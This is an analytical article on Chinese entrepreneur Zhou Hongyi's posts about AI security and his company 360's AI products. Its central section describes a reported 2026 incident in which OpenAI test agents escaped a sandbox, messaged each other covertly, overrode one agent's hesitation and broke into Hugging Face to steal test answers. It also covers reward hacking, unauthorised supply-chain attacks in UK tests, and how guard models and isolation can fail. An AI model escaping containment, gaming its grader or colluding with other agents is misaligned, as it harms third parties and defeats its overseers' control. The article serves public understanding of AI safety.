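# Zhou Hongyi's Weibo and Douyin posts on AI security and large models

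## Who Zhou Hongyi is and how his channels work

Zhou Hongyi (周鸿祎, born 1970) is a Chinese internet entrepreneur who co-founded and chairs the security company Qihoo 360, or just 360. He talks about AI to an audience of millions on Weibo, China's main microblogging service, and on Douyin, the Chinese short-video app from the makers of TikTok, where he goes by "Uncle in Red" (红衣大叔). There, and in speeches and interviews, he argues that AI will certainly slip out of human control, that Chinese models anyone can download will win, and that the defence against dangerous AI is more AI. 360 sells that defence, so when he warned the public in a July 2026 video about an OpenAI model that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, he was also talking about his own market.

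Zhou belongs to the first generation of Chinese internet founders. In 1998 he started 3721, which sold Chinese-language keywords that people could type instead of web addresses. Yahoo bought it in 2004 for 120 million dollars and put him in charge of its China business. He soon left, and in 2005 he and Qi Xiangdong founded 360, which grew on antivirus software and later added a browser and a search engine. The US Commerce Department put 360 on its export blacklist in 2020, and the Defense Department named it a Chinese military company in 2022. Both actions are relevant context for what he says about American motives.

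The company, 三六零 ("three-six-zero"), lists him as chairman and general manager in a 2025 notice to investors, *关于参加2024年度沪市主板人工智能专题集体业绩说明会情况的公告*. He also sits on the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the national political advisory body, where his recent proposals have dealt with AI and cybersecurity, according to CEOInterviews' *Zhou Hongyi on business model*. Since November 2024 he has chaired the first AI committee of the World Internet Conference, which holds China's yearly internet summit in Wuzhen. He was the only chair to come from business, 任 and 杨 (2024) reported in *360集团创始人周鸿祎：把握六大应用场景 走专业大模型之路*. Neither post gives him regulatory power, but both make him something of an insider, with more to lose from an awkward remark than an ordinary influencer has.

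### Where the money comes from

360 offers consumers an AI search app called Nano AI Search and a set of AI office tools. It also sells custom AI systems and cloud-based protection against hackers to companies and government bodies, as the company sets out in 三六零's *2024年度“提质增效重回报”行动方案的年度评估报告及2025年度“提质增效重回报”行动方案* (2025).

360 Security Technology had revenue of 8.69 billion yuan in 2025, a little over a billion US dollars, and made a net profit of 263 million yuan after losing 1.09 billion the year before, according to Quartr's *360 Security Technology (601360) H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, it had revenue of 6.32 billion yuan and a net profit of 324 million. Third-quarter profit fell 32 per cent from a year earlier. In 三六零's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026), the company attributed the fall to weaker investment income.

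Little of that revenue comes from security, which is a bit surprising for a man who speaks as a security expert. The financial reporter 王 (2026) wrote in *费用下降叠加投资收益增长，360上半年扣非净利1.53亿元* that internet advertising and related services brought in 2.08 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, about half of the total. Games, subscriptions and similar services brought in 1.23 billion. Security brought in 310 million, around 7 per cent, though it grew by 22 per cent. The company does not report its AI income separately, so outsiders cannot tell how much its AI products earn.

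Advertising, which depends on attention, is a larger part of Zhou's business than security, which is small but growing. So it is only partly right to see him as a security salesman who frightens people into buying.

### The terms he uses

A large model (大模型) is the kind of AI system behind chatbots. It has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it stores what it has learned as billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Some developers keep these numbers private and let customers use the model only over the internet, while others publish them. Anyone with powerful enough computers can download an open-weight model, run it privately and modify it, and the developer cannot take it back. Zhou calls these models open source, though the term strictly also requires more, such as releasing the training code and data.

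An agent (智能体) is a large model with tools and permissions. It can read files, run programs, look at the results and choose its next step until it finishes the job. In an October 2026 video interview, which the technology outlet TMTPost (钛媒体) published as *周鸿祎谈AI：尽头不是能源，是安全*, Zhou compared the model to a brain and said the agent supplies the hands and feet. He said people can live with a model that writes nonsense when it goes wrong, but an agent can press buttons and run a production line.

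A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and a zero-day is one that the software's maker doesn't know about or hasn't fixed. Zhou compares it to a back door that someone forgot to lock. Even the best hacker has to find the door before writing the code to get through it. He argues that AI now does both steps. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos, his usual point of comparison, find the flaws faster and more cheaply than people can, and an agent that can program writes the attack. He told 钛媒体 that a human hacker who scores 100 is rare, but anyone who has an AI hacker that scores 80 can make a thousand copies of it and run them around the clock.

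Zhou uses "loss of control" (失控) to mean much more than a machine turning on its makers, which is what many English-speaking readers will think of. In the same interview, he included models that make things up at random and agents that break rules that stand between them and their goal. He called loss of control a certainty and left open only the size of the harm, contrasting an escaped pet mouse, which is merely lost, with an escaped tiger, which is dangerous. With a definition this wide, loss of control is certain because every large model sometimes makes things up. The claim is alarming only when applied to agents that break rules on purpose, and that version needs separate evidence.

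### The accounts

In early May 2024 his Douyin account, @红衣大叔周鸿祎, had more than 5.5 million followers and his Weibo account, @周鸿祎, more than 11.5 million. The figures come from *周鸿祎忙而不茫* (2024), which a Chongqing newspaper compiled from other outlets' reports. They are two and a half years old, and he was trying hard to gain followers at the time, with a goal of ten million new ones in 2024.

The name comes from the red shirts he wears in public. During 360's feud with the internet giant Tencent around 2010, people called him the "cannon in red" for his bluntness, and "uncle" is a friendlier version of that persona.

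AI is only one of his subjects. In the spring of 2024 he reviewed cars, shared music at bedtime and filmed himself shaking hands with the founders of Tencent and Xiaomi at an official meeting on thirty years of the Chinese internet. He also held live streams with the head of a carmaker. His views on AI appear among these posts, often as clips a few sentences long. He tends to make his fuller arguments in speeches and long interviews.

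Some of the posts contain hardly any argument. Sina, the web portal company behind Weibo, republishes them on its news site under the "Uncle in Red" name. *AI不是在加速旧世界，而在创造新世界* (红衣大叔周鸿祎, 2026) is a video post that Sina carried at 6 p.m. on 2 August 2026. Its whole text is one sentence, which says that AI is not speeding up the old world but creating a new one, and two hashtags, one for an "AI creation camp" and one for a contest that rewards AI-made content. The sentence works well enough as a slogan, but nobody could check it or usefully disagree with it.

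### Why he posts

By his own account, Zhou posts mostly to save on advertising. In 2024 he pointed to Elon Musk and Huawei's Yu Chengdong as bosses who save their companies advertising costs, and he estimated that Lei Jun's personal fame had been worth more than a billion yuan of advertising to Xiaomi. According to *周鸿祎忙而不茫*, he advised other bosses who wanted to try it not to scold users, because they are not staff; to tell the truth, because an invented persona can collapse at any time; and to grow a thick skin.

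His best-known attempt began on 18 April 2024, when he announced in a Weibo video that he would sell the Maybach he had used for nine years and switch to a Chinese electric car. Carmakers rushed to send him their models. Four days later the carmaker Nezha launched a new car, and Zhou attended the event in his red T-shirt. 360 owned about 9.4 per cent of Nezha's parent company. Zhou denied that he was selling the Maybach to help Nezha and said he wanted to promote the whole Chinese industry, but the timing gives reason to doubt this.

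DoNews' *周鸿祎*, a running list of the technology outlet's headlines about Zhou, records the auction and what followed. Bidding started at 600 yuan and ended on 28 April at 9.9 million. On 2 May the winner still owed the balance, and Zhou explained that the man needed time to raise the money. By June Zhou was admitting that he had expected building a personal brand to be easy and now found it hard. In August a former marketing chief at the carmaker Avatr mocked his qualifications as a car reviewer. In October DoNews reported unpaid wages at Nezha and commented that even Zhou could not carry the brand. He had won a great deal of attention, but it does not seem to have helped Nezha much.

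In January 2025 he tried again, this time offering 100 electric cars as prizes to users of 360's AI search. The campaign ran inside the app.

He gave his fullest account of the method in September 2025, on the entrepreneur Luo Yonghao's podcast *Crossroads*. Episodes average three and a half hours with little cutting, according to Leikeji, so guests can say more than they would in a clip. Zhou argued that a company has to sell its products, and that once all the traffic goes to short video, "you must follow where the users go", in CEOInterviews' translation. He also warned that attention can turn against the person who attracts it, and that anyone who talks a lot will eventually say something wrong.

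There is only thin evidence for one account's claim that he gave up the stunts during 2025. DoNews lists no auction or giveaway after January 2025, and its later headlines concern conference speeches, a software flaw that 360 found and a letter to all staff, which fits a quieter style. But headlines from one outlet can easily miss things, and in the talk with Luo he was still defending building up an audience in preparation for products. The safer reading is that he stopped the car stunts but continued marketing.

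### How his words spread

Zhou's opinions probably reach far more people second-hand than through his own accounts. He usually makes his points first in a video or a talk, which the trade press writes up. 360 repeats them in its own announcements, and software eventually turns the public material into more articles.

Portals can republish his interviews within minutes. TMTPost put its October 2026 interview online at 12:48, and NetEase (网易) republished it at 13:05 under the same headline, *周鸿祎谈AI：尽头不是能源，是安全* (2026). A search for his name will therefore turn up several apparent sources for a remark he made once.

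News coverage can also shift the emphasis of what he says. At the Chongli Forum in January 2026, he spoke about the industry's move from large models to agents and predicted ten billion agents. The headline of the news site Huanqiu's report, *周鸿祎剧透360将发布“短剧智能体” 用户输入剧本即可生成漫剧大片* (2026), instead promoted a 360 product he had mentioned, an agent that makes short animated dramas from a script.

One of his slogans, "governing models with models", shows the longer route. The idea is to have AI systems find, watch and stop the dangerous behaviour of other AI systems. Zhou used the phrase in his November 2024 interview with 任 and 杨, as something 360 had already put into practice. In April 2025 the company used it in a filing to describe its security model. By November 2026 it had reached an article on Sina's finance site that no person wrote. (The spelling drifted as well, from a character meaning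 "control" to one meaning "govern" that sounds exactly the same.)

That article, *周鸿祎说AI来不及踩刹车，人类真能hold住AI吗？* by the account 数码选购课 (2026), has a notice at the bottom stating that AI generated it from public information. It attributes to Zhou the view that people may not be able to brake in time when an agent makes a mistake, along with comparisons to nuclear power and aviation. It dates these remarks only as "recently", gives no occasion for them, and closes by recommending a 360 operating system for AI. Zhou may well have said all of it, but the article is not evidence that he did.

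Coverage of the company's finances has a milder form of the same problem. On 20 August 2026 the site JRJ published 金融界's *三六零中报扭亏为盈，归母净利润2.16亿，拟10派0.5* (2026), which also carried an AI notice and correctly reported that 360 had returned to profit. The same morning 王 added that 204 million yuan had come from investments, mostly from a stake in a bank, a detail a shareholder would want to know.

### What nobody can check

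Outsiders have no complete archive of his posts. If he deletes one, it survives only where somebody copied it, and people mostly copy the ones that made news. Small edits are just as hard to trace. Sina's page for the August 2026 post records an update almost nine minutes after publication but not what changed.

Zhou would have reasons to delete posts. China's internet regulator runs regular campaigns against online influencers, and in 2025 the authorities temporarily took the education influencer Zhang Xuefeng off social media (Index on Censorship, *China is punishing online influencers for spreading doom and gloom*, 2025). Zhou tells millions of people that AI will escape human control, and he also holds official positions, so he has to consider how gloomy he can safely sound. It is unclear whether this has ever changed what he posts.

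View counts are no more reliable, because the platforms produce them and no outsider can audit them. Follower totals include people who stopped watching long ago. No one outside 360 can tell which posts Zhou writes himself and which come from his staff.

The long interviews are the better record, though 钛媒体 made small cuts to its transcript without marking where. A speech or a two-hour conversation shows how Zhou gets from one claim to the next, which a one-line post does not. It therefore matters whether he posted a statement, filmed it, or said it to an interviewer who could ask a follow-up question.

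## The July 2026 video on the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share open AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced a break-in carried out, as far as it could tell, by a system of AI agents rather than a person. Over a weekend, the agents got into part of its infrastructure and performed thousands of actions, reaching some internal datasets and several login credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) named no culprit because the company didn't know who was responsible. The company had already reported the break-in to the police.

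Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said the intruders were its own models. It had been testing how well they could hack, and had reduced their usual refusals so that the test would show their full ability. The models were supposed to work in a sealed environment with one narrow channel for installing software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that channel, reached the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

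OpenAI published a fuller and more embarrassing account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. It said that agents meant to work separately had been leaving each other messages since May. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled the first security alarm in early July didn't grasp what it meant. They repaired the damaged system and restarted the tests, and within days the agents had rebuilt their message board. By 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face. The alert that led OpenAI to them came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. According to *三巨头罕见停战，人类距离AI失控还有多远* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, about 700 agents took part and got into 41 servers.

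Hugging Face had also used AI to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, and said this took hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, because a log full of attack commands looks much the same whether an attacker or a defender submits it. So the company ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai (智谱, Zhipu), on its own machines. Fortune (2026) reported that this detail got even more attention than the attack, and Chinese audiences understandably enjoyed it.

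### What Zhou said

Zhou's video was out by 23 July. TechWeb's *周鸿祎谈OpenAI模型自主攻击Hugging Face事件真正可怕的地方* (2026) quoted it at length but did not say which platform he had posted it on. He repeated an online joke that OpenAI's model does the hacking and Zhipu's does the investigating, then said people should instead pay attention to the safety of agents, which he said had become a real-world problem.

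Zhou finds the incident frightening because it required no malice. He argues that a model trying to finish its task will treat every limit as an obstacle to break through. People used to worry that AI wouldn't listen, but he says the more dangerous problem now may be that it is "too obedient". Given a goal, it will try everything, and it may never stop by itself unless somebody has written a boundary into its constraints. He said the biggest risk from agents is now harmful actions rather than incorrect statements.

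Zhou had already raised this concern at the World AI Conference on 17 July, when nobody outside OpenAI could have known whose agents had broken into Hugging Face. Jiemian's *周鸿祎：AI竞争进入拼落地、拼安全阶段* (2026) reports that he said risks were growing as AI moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

Zhou's description of the agents as "too obedient" is only half right. OpenAI had given them practice targets to attack. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had asked for the practice target, not the real Hugging Face, and it paused. Then another agent posted "GO" on the message board, and the first one carried on. An obedient agent would have stuck to its target and reported that it had failed. These agents were trying to get a passing grade, even when that meant departing from their instructions. Zhou's description also leaves out the agents that behaved well. Some read the message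 board, concluded that the others were doing something unethical, and left. A few sabotaged the transfer of private data.

The quoted parts of the video also leave out that OpenAI had first given the models a hacking task and weakened their safeguards so that they would refuse less. Zhou is right that no human told them to attack Hugging Face. But models set up this way are quite different from an office assistant that starts hacking unprompted.

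### His remedies

Zhou said that a model's refusals are not enough and that protection has to be built into the whole system. He wanted agents to run on isolated networks with only the access they need. He said a person should confirm important actions, someone should monitor everything, and the company should pause or cut off an agent as soon as it does something odd. He also wanted a second agent whose only job is to watch the first. For security, finance and medicine, he wanted companies to have models they can run on their own machines, so that they never have to upload sensitive data in an emergency or depend on someone else's rules about what the model may do.

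Most of this is ordinary security practice, and the incident largely supports it. OpenAI had systems that monitor a model's reasoning but had not switched them on for these tests. It later estimated that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It has since promised stricter isolation, and for the most severe alerts it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

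Isolation looks like a weaker remedy, because OpenAI had it and the models still got through. Human confirmation also needs more careful treatment than a short video can give it. The agent that waited for permission got it from another agent, so a confirmation step only works if the agents cannot forge the approval.

Hugging Face had given nearly the same advice about locally run models a week earlier, recommending that companies have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. It added that this was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. Zhou was restrained here as well, saying the lesson was not simply that a Chinese model had beaten an American one, though that claim would have easily won him applause.

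Four days later, 每日热点资讯's *周鸿祎解读Open AI智能体逃逸* (2026) reported that Zhou called the incident a "watershed" and a case of goal-driven loss of control, not AI awakening. The article then promoted 360 by citing unnamed industry analysts who thought that only companies with experience in both AI and cybersecurity could lead in this field, and by describing 360 as such a company.

### The longer argument

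Zhou made his full case in the October interview with TMTPost. He repeated his points that agents can act, that models such as Mythos find software flaws and that anyone who has an AI hacker can copy it, and added a fourth, that AI may start to improve itself. He admitted that nobody has a mature method for self-improvement yet and relied on what OpenAI and Anthropic say about their internal work, but he compared self-improving AI to a virus, which people can never wipe out because it keeps evolving. He said the four points show that AI has great destructive power, which he did not count as harm in itself.

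Outside testing supports the claim about Mythos. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over one of the institute's simulated company networks from start to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

He then described three ways AI can go wrong. Bad people can misuse it, which he did not consider the AI's fault. It can make random errors, because a large model calculates with probabilities and sometimes gets a bad result by chance. It can also pursue a goal so hard that its moral training stops working, which worries him most.

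Zhou said that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards success. He argued that people always give an agent a goal, because it is useless without one, and that the goal gives it something like a will. If the goal is strong enough, he said, the moral lessons added afterwards no longer restrain the agent. He called those lessons "ideology class", after the compulsory political courses in Chinese schools, and compared the agent to a well-dressed gentleman in a zombie film who is looting the supermarket within a week. In his view, one step of a ten-step job may well go against human interests, and the agent doesn't need to be conscious for any of this to happen. He said that in 360's own tests, an agent that found the answers in another folder would always cheat first.

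He also told the story of an AI that makes ballpoint pens until it runs out of materials and decides that humans are competing with it for resources. The story is a version of the paperclip thought experiment. It illustrates the argument but adds no evidence for it.

### Does reward make loss of control inevitable?

Researchers call the behaviour in Zhou's folder example reward hacking, which means that a model gets the reward in a way its trainers didn't intend. OpenAI's August account gives an example from a decade ago, when an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect the same targets and never finished the race.

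Some of Zhou's best evidence comes from the same account. OpenAI named cheating as a main cause of the incident. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, complicated forms of cheating became more common, and the training then reinforced them. The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Many agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days and gained no points by it.

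Training by reward can therefore produce the behavior Zhou describes, but there is less support for his claim that it is inevitable. When OpenAI ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. The company is also changing its training to reward models for saying that a task is broken or for stopping safely. If this works, which OpenAI has not yet shown, the problem lies in rewarding the wrong things, and developers can do something about it.

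Simple arithmetic supports a version of "inevitable". If an agent has a probability *p* of breaking out on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one break-out in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, five thousand runs give a 99 per cent chance of at least one break-out. If *p* falls a hundredfold, that chance drops to about 5 per cent, but half a million runs bring it back to 99 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and the real agents were not independent, since they shared their discoveries. Still, with millions of agents at work, some loss of control is close to certain even when each agent is fairly reliable.

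Not all of the measured rates are tiny. In September AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, would attack the software supply chain in simulations where nobody had authorised it to. It did so in 29.2 per cent of them (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The model stayed within bounds in most runs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every model today will do anything to reach its goal. But according to AISI, it attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models did, so the trend is going the wrong way.

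None of this makes a catastrophe likely. In October, Zhou asked himself whether loss of control would lead to such serious results and answered that today it probably would not. He said the greatest danger was uncertainty. People inside the American labs have gone further. Huxiu reported that Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10 per cent. Zhou gave no number. He is less worried than some AI developers about what would follow if AI escaped its limits, though he is surer than most people that it will.

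In the same interview, Zhou said that humans will be unable to resist fully automated attacks once they exist, which is in tension with his reassurance about today.

### The accelerator and the brake

Zhou thinks the American labs are showing off their safety problems to prove that they have AI as capable as an ordinary person. According to him, the labs announced that such AI had arrived because they felt pressure from Chinese models. He joked that a lab is embarrassed to claim it has reached that level if it can't say its model has got out of control and done some hacking. He accepted that the problems are real but suspected "some exaggeration". He said Google's incident looked more like something the company had arranged itself, but he offered no evidence.

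Zhou complains that AI companies press the accelerator while shouting for the brakes. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed, according to Huxiu. OpenAI had said in August that its largest planned training run of this kind was on hold, at significant cost. But it kept developing models, and by December AISI had tested both GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

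The charge of exaggeration holds up less well. OpenAI did use dramatic language ("unprecedented", "warning shot"), and a company looks powerful when it says that its secret model got past its security controls. But OpenAI's second account made it look worse than the first, because it included missed warnings going back to May. Huxiu also described an earlier case, in which OpenAI's agents flooded a public software library with more than 2,000 malicious packages in May. OpenAI did not tell those affected, and outside researchers exposed the incident four months later. If OpenAI had wanted to boast about how dangerous its AI was, it could have publicized that incident itself.

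Zhou also believes the labs want strict rules that latecomers cannot meet, much as countries with nuclear weapons want nobody else to have them. He thinks they also want tougher American sanctions to slow down Chinese open models. The fear about open models has some basis, since the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models in July, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). But Zhou showed no evidence that the labs publicise incidents to get such rules, and he himself pointed out that Trump and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed the labs' alarm.

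### The view that it is all a trick

Some people in China go much further than Zhou and call the talk of AI danger "Star Wars 2.0", after the American missile-defence plan of the 1980s, which is popularly said to have lured the Soviet Union into ruinous spending. They think China should ignore the warnings and carry on. Others say, more harshly, that the labs have spent too much money and need a scapegoat. Zhou called these views partly reasonable but one-sided. He said that American schemes run deep but the danger from AI is not a lie, even if many of the stories are less mysterious than the labs make them sound.

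The suspicion was common enough for *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, to take it up. On 8 September it published *智能体时代，如何保障安全* (2026), a video programme on the incident with Zhou as the guest. The introduction set out two opinions: that AI had "awakened", and that the Americans had deliberately left a back door open and staged the incident for the headlines. *Qiushi* published no transcript with the video, so the October interview is a better record of Zhou's views. The invitation suggests that a warning about AI escaping control was acceptable in official media, at least when the AI was American.

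The order of events counts against the theory that the break-in was staged. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police and went public five days before OpenAI came forward. If the break-in was staged, either Hugging Face was involved and lied to the police, or OpenAI staged a crime against another company and then confessed. The security firm CrowdStrike also helped to check what the models had done, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. Their independence was limited, because OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, Fortune (2026) reported, which left out the missed signs in May. That is a fair reason to want a wider investigation, but it isn't evidence that the break-in was staged.

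### What the British evidence adds

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which tracks real attacks, reported "a marked rise" since September in those that used AI. AI had let attackers work faster, more cheaply and more persistently, partly because they could use cheap open models, but "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. This fits Zhou's picture of tireless copies of a merely good hacker, but fits less well with his enthusiasm for open models. Because these attacks involved people misusing AI, the finding is not evidence either way about agents that slip out of control by themselves.

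A week later AISI published a test of the best models on a simulated company network with a proper security design and no planted way in (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had switched the safeguards off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The NCSC called the result a step change in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. This is compatible with its recent finding of nothing novel in real attacks, which described what criminals were doing in the autumn rather than what a leading model can do in a laboratory.

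The result is evidence against the view that the hacking stories are American propaganda, because a British government body, AISI, ran the test. In October, Zhou said that many of the labs' stories might come true in two or three years if AI overtook very clever hackers. That timeline now looks too long, since AI had the hacking ability within seven weeks. But AISI had told the model to break in, so the test measured its skill rather than whether it would disobey.

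Zhou and the NCSC differ most on what defenders should do. He told TMTPost that the traditional approach to network security no longer works and that only AI can fight AI. In November the NCSC said that established practice still holds, but that organisations that neglect the basics have less room for error. The NCSC had the better case for the attacks it had seen by then. The December test makes its advice look less reliable, because AISI's network had the basics in place and the model got through every time.

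## How he promotes 360's own AI as the answer

Zhou's slogan "governing models with models" (以模治模) has grown to cover finding software flaws, defending networks and monitoring agents as they work. 360 has fairly good evidence that its AI finds flaws, but it has shown much less evidence that its AI can defend a network or control other agents.

### How the slogan grew

In July 2024, before he used the phrase, Zhou was already arguing that only AI could counter AI-assisted attacks, though he was mostly thinking of criminals who use AI to write attack software and build phishing sites. He was also already promoting a 360 product alongside the argument. *360 Group invest in cybersecurity large models* (Ma, 2024) reports that the company's security model consisted of six smaller models for jobs such as detecting attacks and tracing intruders, and that Zhou announced it would be free to customers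 who bought standard 360 products.

By May 2025 he was using the slogan for dangers inside the models. Gu (2025), in *2025上合组织论坛*, reported a speech in Tianjin in which Zhou proposed using a security model to stop other models from making things up and to protect them from prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. He worried that a misled agent might send an important email to the wrong person or stop a production line. In the same speech he asked regulators to be lenient with companies over ordinary mistakes caused by the technology, much as "safe harbour" rules protected early internet firms. Relying on a technical fix instead of strict rules would suit 360, which sells the fix.

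By the time he was back in Tianjin on 2 September 2026, the slogan covered nearly everything 360 does in AI security. The business site Caijing carried the company's account, *网络空间安全（天津）论坛，周鸿祎亮出360"倚天屠龙"最新实战数据* (2026), which ends with a notice that the text is corporate publicity and that readers should check it themselves. Much of what follows about 360's products comes from similar material.

### How it is supposed to work

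360's flaw-hunting system, Tulongfeng (图龙锋), is a group of agents that divide up the work of a hacking team. They first work out how somebody might attack a program and pick its riskiest parts. Then they follow data through the code from file to file, looking for places where it could do damage. When they find a likely flaw, they build a sealed test environment, write an attack and run it. CBINews' *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026) says this last step is meant to ensure that every reported flaw is confirmed. Afterwards the agents review how they did.

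Yitianzhen (仪天阵) handles defense and is built on the assumption that the enemy is already inside the network. Its agents identify which security alerts are real and respond around the clock. Zhou calls this moving from "human wave tactics" to "self-driving". He explained why he thinks it necessary in TMTPost's *周鸿祎一小时密集输出* (2026). An attacker's flaws, he said, are now like drones that cost a few thousand dollars each, while defenders shoot at them with missiles that cost a hundred thousand or a million and run out before the drones do.

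The guard agents are for companies that may soon have thousands of AI agents working for them. In his October interview with TMTPost, Zhou said he wanted guards that can see what the working agents do, order them to stop and shut down the sandbox, the closed environment in which an agent runs. In September, 360 asked for similar controls to make agents "auditable, open to intervention and stoppable", in the words of the Securities Times report.

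### The guard can fail too

The guard is also a model, so it can make things up and an attacker can mislead it. If Zhou is right that a strong enough goal overrides a model's moral training, it's not clear why the guard would be exempt, since it has a goal too.

A second model can still help. If an agent breaks a rule on one job in a thousand and the guard misses one violation in ten, a violation gets through on one job in ten thousand, provided the two failures are independent. But if whatever misled the agent also misleads the guard, which is quite likely when the two were trained similarly, the figure stays close to one in a thousand. A buyer would want to know how often the guard fails on jobs where the agent has failed, but 360's publicity doesn't include that figure.

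Zhou doesn't seem to have answered this objection directly. He came closest in June, when he told reporters about the Safe Lobster (安全龙虾). 360 had spent half a year trying to stop a freely reasoning agent from deleting files and damaging machines. According to TMTPost, the company gave up because nobody could predict what such an agent would do next. It decided instead to isolate the agent in a separate virtual machine or a cloud "office", away from the company's internal network, and allow it only approved tools.

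This reply is sensible, but it departs somewhat from the slogan. Denying an agent a permission is much simpler than having a model judge whether the agent is misbehaving. Isolation can fail too, as OpenAI found in July. Still, a guard model is a reasonable addition to strict permissions, but not a reasonable replacement for them. Zhou expects no final victory, and has compared security workers to Sisyphus.

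### The June launch

Zhou presented Tulongfeng and Yitianzhen on 24 June 2026 at ISC.AI, a security conference in Beijing. He marketed them together as "Yitian Tulong", after a famous martial arts novel about a sword and a sabre, and billed Tulongfeng as China's Mythos.

The timing helped Zhou, because Washington had just ordered Anthropic to stop offering Mythos 5 and the more restricted Fable 5 to foreigners, and Anthropic had switched both off for everyone. In the text of the speech, Sina's *ISC.AI 2026 周鸿祎演讲全文* (2026), he argued that the Americans were treating a model that finds software flaws as a national weapon, which he called a "cyber nuclear weapon". He also complained that Chinese companies had no place in Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos to check their own systems. He described the result as "one-way transparency",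 because Americans could search Chinese software for holes while the Chinese could not do the same to American software.

By 1 July, Washington had reportedly lifted the order, as *Qihoo 360* (Antipov, 2026) noted on a Russian security site. Zhou's complaint about Glasswing didn't depend on the order, though, and is a fair reason for China to want its own tool.

His claim that 360 already had one is harder to accept. He said that Tulongfeng had "Mythos-equivalent capabilities" and was better in some respects, while admitting that Chinese models were 20 to 30 per cent behind in basic ability. He explained away the gap by saying that the Americans were raising a genius hacker while 360 was organising a professional team. AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a Reuters story, also reports his claim that only 360 had made this approach work.

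Using a team of AI agents is a sound approach, but 360 isn't the only company doing it. Microsoft has built a flaw-finding system from more than 100 specialised agents and several models. It found all 21 flaws that the company had planted in a test driver and raised no false alarms. So a good team of agents can make up for some weakness in the underlying model.

Zhou also launched the "Rock Shield" (磐石之盾), an alliance with about 20 Chinese makers of chips, operating systems and other basic technology, and offered to search critical infrastructure for flaws at no charge. He wanted to limit access to Tulongfeng to approved organisations, because open access would let anyone hack. Anthropic restricted Mythos in much the same way. Zhou's position seems inconsistent with his support for open models.

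### Ten thousand flaws, 212 of them verified

360's totals rose quickly. Huanqiu's *360发现全球高危漏洞 漏洞挖掘智能体首次披露* (2026) reported an early figure in April, before 360 had publicly named the system, and the Yangtse Evening Post (2026) reported the latest in November.

| Date in 2026 | Flaws 360 says it found | Flaws confirmed by others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | nearly 1,000 | over 50 high-severity ones, by national databases and software makers | Huanqiu |
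| 24 June | 3,432 | 105, by Chinese authorities | AsiaOne |
| 2 September | over 10,000 | 212, by authorities the company did not name | Caijing |
| 4 November | over 15,000 | no figure | Yangtse Evening Post |

The confirmed share fell from about 3 per cent in June to about 2 per cent in September. If the September total includes the June one, 360 reported more than 6,500 further flaws over the summer and the authorities confirmed another 107. The rest are not necessarily false. Checking takes time, software makers are struggling with the volume of AI reports, and many of the flaws may be too minor to pursue. But "over 10,000" is a count of what 360's system reported, and without a public list, outsiders can't tell how many of those flaws matter.

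Some figures in the publicity could be mistaken for measurements of Tulongfeng. Caijing reported Zhou as saying in Lianyungang in September that flaw-hunting had become a hundred times faster and its cost had fallen to a thousandth, but he was describing the effect of AI in general. He had used the same numbers for Mythos in his June speech, though TMTPost reported that week that he put the fall in cost at only a hundredfold. He told the conference that Mythos needs perhaps under 1,000 dollars of computing to find a valuable flaw, and that a good zero-day can sell for a million dollars or more on the black market. Dividing that selling price by the computing cost gives roughly a thousand, but the ratio doesn't show how far the cost of finding flaws has fallen. Zhou did not explain whether he got the number that way.

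### What outsiders confirm

360's best find is in Microsoft Office. The company says its agent took minutes to locate a critical flaw that had gone unnoticed for eight years and could give an attacker control of a computer when its owner opened a document. Huanqiu reported that Microsoft's security team thanked 360 for it.

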